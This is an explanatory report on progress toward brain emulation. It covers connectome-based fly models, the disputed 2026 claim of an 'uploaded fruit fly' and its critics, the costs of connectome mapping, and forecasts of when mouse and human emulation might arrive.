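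The wiring and the task together did not determine how every cell responded. In some versions of the model, a motion detector called T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in the fly. In others it responded to downward motion or had no preference. The three groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. The correct group was best by less than half a percent, so performance alone would have given a modeller little reason to prefer it. A recording from T4c identifies the correct group and also determines the responses of two cell types that feed into T4c. This is encouraging for emulation because it suggests that a few recordings can settle many unknowns, at least in a circuit whose task is already known. For most of the fly's brain, nobody could specify such a task.

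### What the map leaves out

Like the worm's map, the fly's gives no synaptic strengths, delays or firing thresholds. Within limits, wrong guesses about these numbers may not matter much. When Shiu and colleagues raised or lowered their one constant by 30 percent, adjusting the sensory input to compensate, accuracy fell only to 88 and 85 percent. Whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory matters more. When they treated glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false positives in the light experiment rose from 1 to 16 percent.

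Neither model includes neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how neurons respond. Shiu and colleagues had to treat the neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine as ordinary excitatory cells. A real fly's response to sugar depends on how hungry it is, but the model does not represent hunger.

The model also has no plasticity, the strengthening and weakening of synapses through which animals learn, so it can react but cannot form new memories. The wiring map records the synapses at the moment of death, but not the rules by which they change.

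### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

In early March 2026 the San Francisco startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked toward slices of banana, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate. A display beside the fly showed flickering neurons. A couple of days later Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). Millions of people saw the claim. *A Fly Has Been Uploaded* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, repeated it and said that "this is not a simulation", but noted that Eon had not published the work.

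Eon then explained the system in a technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Its engineers, who include Philip Shiu, had joined the 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly v2, a simulated fly body with 87 joints that another group had built from an X-ray scan. When the virtual fly's leg touches sugar, or dust collects on its antennae, the software activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The software then reads a few hand-picked neurons, mostly descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body. It uses one type for forward speed, two for steering, others for grooming, and MN9 for feeding. It passes the result to controllers already trained to move the limbs by imitating real flies. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its sensory input changes, and the loop repeats.

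So the brain model's output determines whether the simulated fly walks, turns, grooms or eats, but it does not control the individual leg movements. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord do much of that work. A map of the brain and nerve cord together, published in *Nature* in June 2026, suggests that these neurons do more than carry out the brain's commands. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes local circuits that share control of behaviour. Eon replaced these circuits with the trained controllers.

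Andregg argued that the wiring, the synapse counts, the signs and the simplest kind of neuron model had been enough to give the fly "91% behavior accuracy". If the wiring holds that much of the information, emulation should be easier than many people expect. The 2024 results give this argument some support, but the 91 percent comes from the 164 predictions about single neurons and circuits, and nobody had measured it on the virtual fly. The announcement by Eon's co-founder, which Human Progress reposted, instead gives "95% accuracy" for motor behaviour, which is the model's score in the light experiment.

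Eon disclosed the demo's limits. Andregg wrote that the fly could not form long-term memories and that the company could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body. In its technical post, Eon described the visual activity as somewhat "decorative", since it hardly affects what the fly does, and acknowledged that its engineers set the links between brain and body by hand, somewhat arbitrarily. It also cautioned against taking the demo as proof that structure alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour. Andregg nevertheless called the result "a real uploaded animal", and later told The Verge that uploading comes in levels.

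The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston replied in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) that the brain model could be replaced by a short script that makes the simulated fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same, because the body model supplies the fly-like movement. If using some real wiring makes a model a partial upload, then the Shiu model was already one before Eon used it, and so is every other model built on anatomical data. Zeleznikow-Johnston thinks an upload must be able to do whatever the original fly could, including in situations nobody planned for.

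The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, made a related complaint in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argued that a body with built-in balance and gait turns almost any signal into plausible steps, which hides the brain model's mistakes. The setting may have hidden them too, by leaving only one sensible thing to do at each moment. Carboncopies also pointed out that the flickering neurons in the video came from the Lappalainen model, while the Shiu model steered the body. It wants developers to compare a model's internal activity with a living fly's, for instance in the ring of neurons that the fly uses as a compass.

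Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long argued for preserving brains so that people might one day upload them, was the harshest critic. On X, he accused Eon of claiming a victory that belongs to the fly researchers who are still working toward it. He thought the field mostly lacked a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves electrically and chemically, and he expected compiling one to take many years, possibly decades.

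Few people dispute what Eon built. *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Shiu himself told The Transmitter it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Defining levels of upload is reasonable, but it requires a measure, and Eon was still drafting one in March. Joining a brain model to a body is useful engineering, but the video adds almost nothing to the 2024 paper as evidence about emulation, because Eon did not show that scrambling the wiring would make the virtual fly behave any worse.

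### A worm's brain in a fly's body

A virtual fly can move well without a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks, flies and steers by sight, controlled by a neural network trained on recordings of real flies. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) gave a virtual fly the wrong connectome. The paper appeared as a preprint about two weeks after Eon's announcement and in the journal *eLife* in August.

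The team kept the worm's wiring fixed. Sensory signals from a simulated fly body went into the worm network, and a separate artificial network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The team trained this translator by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards the network for getting closer to a target, here the leg movements of a walking fly. The sphinx learned to walk realistically, although a worm has no legs and its brain contains nothing about using them.

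Behaviour cannot show that a brain model is right if the wrong brain can produce the same behaviour. Only the sphinx's translator is trained, and it has enough adjustable numbers to find useful patterns in almost any active network. The same problem arises whenever modellers put a trainable layer between a connectome and a body. Srinivas Turaga, a senior author of the Lappalainen study, told The Transmitter that a random network connected to NeuroMechFly in Eon's way might walk as well, and that without published details nobody could tell whether Eon's model did better.

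The experiment also has gaps, which the *eLife* reviewers set out. Brunton and colleagues wrote that a randomly connected network would do as well as the worm's, but they did not test one. Worms crawl with a rhythm, so the worm network may have supplied a real rhythm that the translator adapted to walking. Rhythmic walking may also be an unusually easy test, and the reviewers doubted that a worm's wiring would do as well at navigating by sight. The sphinx also differs from Eon's system, in which engineers set the links by hand.

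One reviewer asked how the team could have known that the model was meaningless if they had not built it that way. The 2024 fly study partly answers this. When Shiu and colleagues scrambled the wiring, the response vanished. They also predicted the effects of individual neurons, which others could test by switching those neurons on or off in a fly. A model built on a worm's connectome could not make those predictions, even if it walked well.

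### The fly plays Doom

Google and Janelia released the male fly's map on 3 September 2026, and within days programmers were using it to play video games. Alex Wormuth connected it to the shooting game Doom. Gizmodo reported that each frame of the game stimulated sensory neurons, the resulting neural activity operated the controls, and damage in the game triggered two dopamine neurons as a form of punishment. In Jessica Paquette's Super Mario 64 version, Mario jumped and kept running into walls. Others tried Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

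Because this map includes the nerve cord, programmers no longer need a substitute for it. But in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the code behind the demos and found that most of those with code to check did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber player's creator said it had overtrained on one track and could not play others, so it was making little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, as the sphinx did, or used training to adjust the connections, and in both cases the fly's wiring was irrelevant to the result. Similarly, the dopamine signal in Doom can teach the model something only if the programmer adds a rule for changing the connections, because the map does not contain one.

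Mineault enjoyed the demos and thought some real science might come of them, but he wrote that getting an intact connectome to run the whole way from sensation to movement "remains a research-grade problem".

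## How the maps have been turned into dates

The simplest way to get a date from the maps is to extend the trend in their size. For example, the worm map of 1986 had 302 neurons and the adult fly map of 2024 had 139,255, or 461 times as many after 38 years. If the growth was steady, the largest map doubled every 4.3 years. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 618,000 times as many as the fly map. Mapping that many would take about 19 more doublings, which at the same rate would take until about 2107.

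Starting from a later map gives a much earlier date. The hemibrain, the partial fly map of 2020, had about 25,000 neurons, counting the incomplete ones. Going from there to the whole fly brain took four years, and at that pace a human map would arrive around 2055. The male fly's map, which was published in a journal two years after the female's, has only 20 percent more neurons. At the pace between those two maps, a human map would not arrive until the 2170s.

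| Maps compared | Doubling time | Mouse map (70 million neurons) | Human map (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm 1986, female fly 2024 | 4.3 years | 2063 | 2107 |
| Partial fly 2020, female fly 2024 | 1.6 years | 2038 | 2055 |
| Female fly 2024, male fly 2026 | 7.7 years | 2093 | 2172 |

The dates vary this much because the neuron count rises in jumps: it stays nearly level while researchers map more flies, and will jump when someone finishes a larger animal. The neuron count also understates the work ahead. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, puts its brain at about 6,500 times the volume.

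These are all dates for a wiring map, not an emulation. The worm has had a wiring map for 40 years, and no one has emulated the worm.

### What a map costs

Cost is a better guide to when a map could arrive than neuron counts are. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent maps of larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

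The mouse figure is probably too low for the methods behind it, because mammalian neurons are larger and have more branches. Maximilian Schons, a physician who led the work on the 2025 emulation report, estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron, which would come to $70 billion for a mouse. Schons considers $1 billion a feasible budget for a whole brain. Meeting that budget would require the full price per neuron to fall to roughly $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

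In 2023 the British health charity Wellcome estimated what it would take to map a mouse brain with electron microscopes. According to Schons, 20 microscopes would run for about five years at a cost of $200 million to $300 million, human proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole job would take up to 17 years. Payne also lists about $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images. On these figures, proofreading would be 86 to 95 percent of the total cost. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the labour at about 100,000 person-years and recommends a whole mouse map as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years.

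### What has become cheaper since 2023

In May 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tracing system designed to reduce proofreading. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had checked. The network scores how closely each possible join between two fragments resembles a real neuron, and the system rejects implausible joins. Schons reports that this cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.

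Google has since improved PATHFINDER. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, added artificial neuron shapes to its training data and reduced its errors on mouse axons by 4.4 percent. They calculate that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a complete mouse brain. If the work shrinks in proportion to the errors, the original PATHFINDER would have left about 3,600 person-years of proofreading, and the improved version would leave about 3,400. The speed Schons quotes for the original, 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour, gives almost the same figure for that version.

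The estimate of 3,400 person-years is about 29 times lower than Wellcome's 100,000. The 80-fold improvement is measured from a different starting estimate. At the labour rates implied by Wellcome's figures, 3,400 person-years would cost roughly $240 million to $710 million. Schons describes a path to a whole mouse map in about five years for $100 million, but elsewhere in the same essay puts the first one in the low hundreds of millions. Reaching $100 million would therefore require further gains in proofreading as well as cheaper imaging.

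So far developers have measured these gains on small blocks of tissue and projected them to a whole brain. Januszewski and Rieger themselves describe whole mammalian brains as "far out of reach". *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, June 2026) still called proofreading the step that limits the speed of mapping. It released more than 716,000 expert corrections to mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps for others to use in training models.

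Expansion microscopy could make the imaging cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, which swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly. Once the tissue is large enough, an ordinary light microscope can show synapses. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) showed that the method can support tracing. The method also lets researchers stain particular proteins, such as synaptic receptors, which electron microscopes mostly cannot distinguish. The samples are still small. A grant summary on HigherGov sets a goal of expanding more than one cubic millimetre to the necessary degree, which it describes as about ten times the current limit. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres.

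The non-profit E11 Bio combines expansion with protein barcodes in a method called PRISM. Researchers inject a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 protein tags. Every infected neuron picks up a random set of tags, one of 262,143 possible combinations, and makes those proteins throughout its length. Antibodies then reveal the tags, and the software uses the combination to recognise pieces of the same neuron, even across a gap where tissue is missing.

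In *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) labelled neurons with barcodes in a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus. Software traced a labelled neuron eight times as far before making an error as it did in single-colour images of the same tissue. About 80 percent of the cells had a barcode that was unique within the sample. A whole mouse brain would need far more tags, because its 70 million neurons greatly outnumber the combinations these tags can form.

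In December 2024, Payne predicted a hundredfold fall in cost and a map of the whole mouse brain within five years, with the volume imaged growing about tenfold each year. To cover the whole brain, the 2025 sample would have to grow 50,000-fold. Even if the volume grew tenfold every year without exception, that would take until the middle of 2030, slightly past the end of Payne's five years.

The US programme is moving more slowly. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched BRAIN CONNECTS in 2023 and wants a complete mouse map and a less detailed human one, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. Harvard is due to map 10 cubic millimetres, a fiftieth of a mouse brain, by August 2028, according to NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS*. NIH is also funding the Allen Institute to map another block of the same size. Schons gives 2033 as the target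 for having the infrastructure to map a whole mouse brain, not for finishing the map. In 2026 NIH was still inviting proposals for scalable mapping methods, with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027, according to its *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*.

In 2021 John Ngai, who directs the BRAIN Initiative, told the Simons Foundation (2021) that technology would need at least five years to catch up before scientists could start on a mouse map. Five years later, they are preparing with blocks a fiftieth the size of a mouse brain. But after a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex was published in 2025, the neuroscientist Davi Bock, who had no part in it, told Zimmer (2025) of *The New York Times* that mapping the whole brain was "totally doable". A whole-brain map in the 2030s looks reasonable to expect if it is funded, though having one as early as 2030 would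 require nearly everything to go right.

### Forecasts of emulation itself

Early forecasts were based mostly on projections of computing power. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power a brain model would need at different levels of detail and when computers would provide it. They concluded that a human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if modelling neurons' electrical behaviour provided enough detail. Sandberg later built a probability model that also included uncertainty about scanning and neuroscience, and its median arrival date was around 2060.

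The computing hardware needed for brain emulation largely exists. Schons estimates that a mouse model with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20 of today's graphics processors, and a human one about 20,000. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 processors, 120 times slower than real time. But they had to guess its wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show individual neurons, and they gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Computing power alone was therefore not enough for an emulation, and later forecasts put more weight on biological data.

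The broadest set of opinions comes from a survey of 312 neuroscientists by Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, in *What are memories made of?*, published in *PLOS One* in 2025. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 had presented at a conference on computational neuroscience. They gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of a species. The median answers were:

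| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median of 2125 for humans is imprecise because respondents had to choose from a list of years that went from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. It could stand for anything from about 2110 to the late 2130s. The sample is also selective, since only 12 percent of the memory specialists and 7 percent of the others responded.

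Most respondents could have known about the fly map, which the FlyWire team had posted in June 2023, according to the forum post *FlyWire Consortium Releases Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. The memory specialists had finished the survey by 20 September 2024, before *Nature* published the map on 2 October. Most of the other group received their invitations on 3 October. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues suggest that the fly feeding model may have made respondents more optimistic about how much brain structure can reveal, but they had no earlier survey for comparison.

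Schons's dates are much earlier. He expects a well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, between 2029 and 2034. This would take one organised project to record and map many animals, at a cost of about $100 million. If the project succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

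He says costs could be ten times higher than his estimates, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would push the human date to nearly 2100. He also assumes that mapping will keep getting cheaper. At today's prices for microscopes and storage, he estimates that the first human map alone would cost about $100 billion, more than his budget for the whole emulation.

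Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, has set much earlier target dates for emulating the mouse and human brains. These dates depend on its chief executive's view that a wiring map already supplies most of what an emulation needs. If that view is right, a mouse emulation could follow soon after a map of the whole mouse brain, but no such map exists to test it on.

### Why the dates differ

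The dates of 2125 and the late 2040s differ partly because they refer to different kinds of emulation. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues defined an emulation as a digital version of a brain that responds to everything just as the original did. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals or people and to represent a typical brain, without anyone's memories or personality. He treats copying a particular person as a further and more speculative step, so someone could accept both dates without contradiction.

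Forecasters also disagree about whether faster mapping brings emulation closer at the same rate. It would if the map were the main thing missing, but in the worm it was not, which led Kaufman to his very long estimate in 2011. Schons replies that small animals can be awkward to record for reasons specific to them, and he uses a validated emulation of a fly or fish as the milestone for larger brains. This is a better milestone than another map because it tests the whole process, but nobody has reached it yet, and his later dates depend on it.

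Good recordings of a mouse's brain activity will be harder to get than a map of its wiring. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would require 14 billion measurements a second, about 700 times the best rate so far, and light cannot reach most of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to measure wiring, proteins and activity together in small animals, learn how to predict activity from wiring and proteins, and apply the result to mammals.

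Whether this will work is probably the most important open question for the dates. It is encouraging that a recording from one cell type in the fly's motion circuit helped settle how others behave, but the worm's wiring predicted its measured responses badly. Neuroscientists are divided too. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked them how likely it was that a well-preserved brain could in theory yield at least some long-term memories, the median answer was 41 percent, but answers clustered around 10 and 75 percent. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of building an emulation from such a brain was 40 percent with only general data on the species' neurons, and 62 percent with recordings from the same animal.

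A zebrafish could soon provide a better test. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva as it performed tasks, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons expected the finished map in 2026, but the team does not appear to have released it by early December. Once the map is released, modellers can check how much the wiring improves predictions of the fish's activity. A large improvement would make Schons's mouse date more believable. If the improvement is small, that would suggest that most of the work of emulating bigger brains will remain after they are mapped.

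The other disagreement is over how much AI can speed up the work. AI has already cut the largest cost in Wellcome's estimate, and it could write much of the modelling software and help choose experiments. Schons still doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole process. Chemical reactions and work with living animals can only go so fast, many steps must be done in sequence, and laboratory skills take years to learn. A discovery could also add work, for instance by showing that modellers need hundreds of protein measurements to predict what a neuron does.

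More money could shorten some of those delays. A hundred microscopes could image in one year what twenty would image in five, and robots could prepare many samples at once. Steps that depend on earlier results are harder to shorten. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before anyone can study how their synapses change, and an emulation must reproduce those changes if it is to learn. Preparing a human brain for scanning takes weeks and destroys it, so a careful team would want a working mouse emulation first.

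One argument in the debate over AI risk, based on these delays, is that general AI that can do most intellectual work will probably arrive within 20 years and therefore before a human emulation. Even with that AI's help, according to this argument, an emulation would take at least about another year, though six months might be enough if every stage worked the first time and billions of dollars were available for equipment.

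The year is a minimum, because nobody knows how many experiments it would take to learn the rules by which synapses change. But if general AI comes that soon, the survey's median of 2125 is a poor guide, since research would no longer move at its past pace. The survey had no section on AI, so its respondents may have had very different assumptions about it. Schons's estimate of the late 2040s already includes some help from AI. AI would have to shorten the experiments as well as the analysis to move his dates much earlier.
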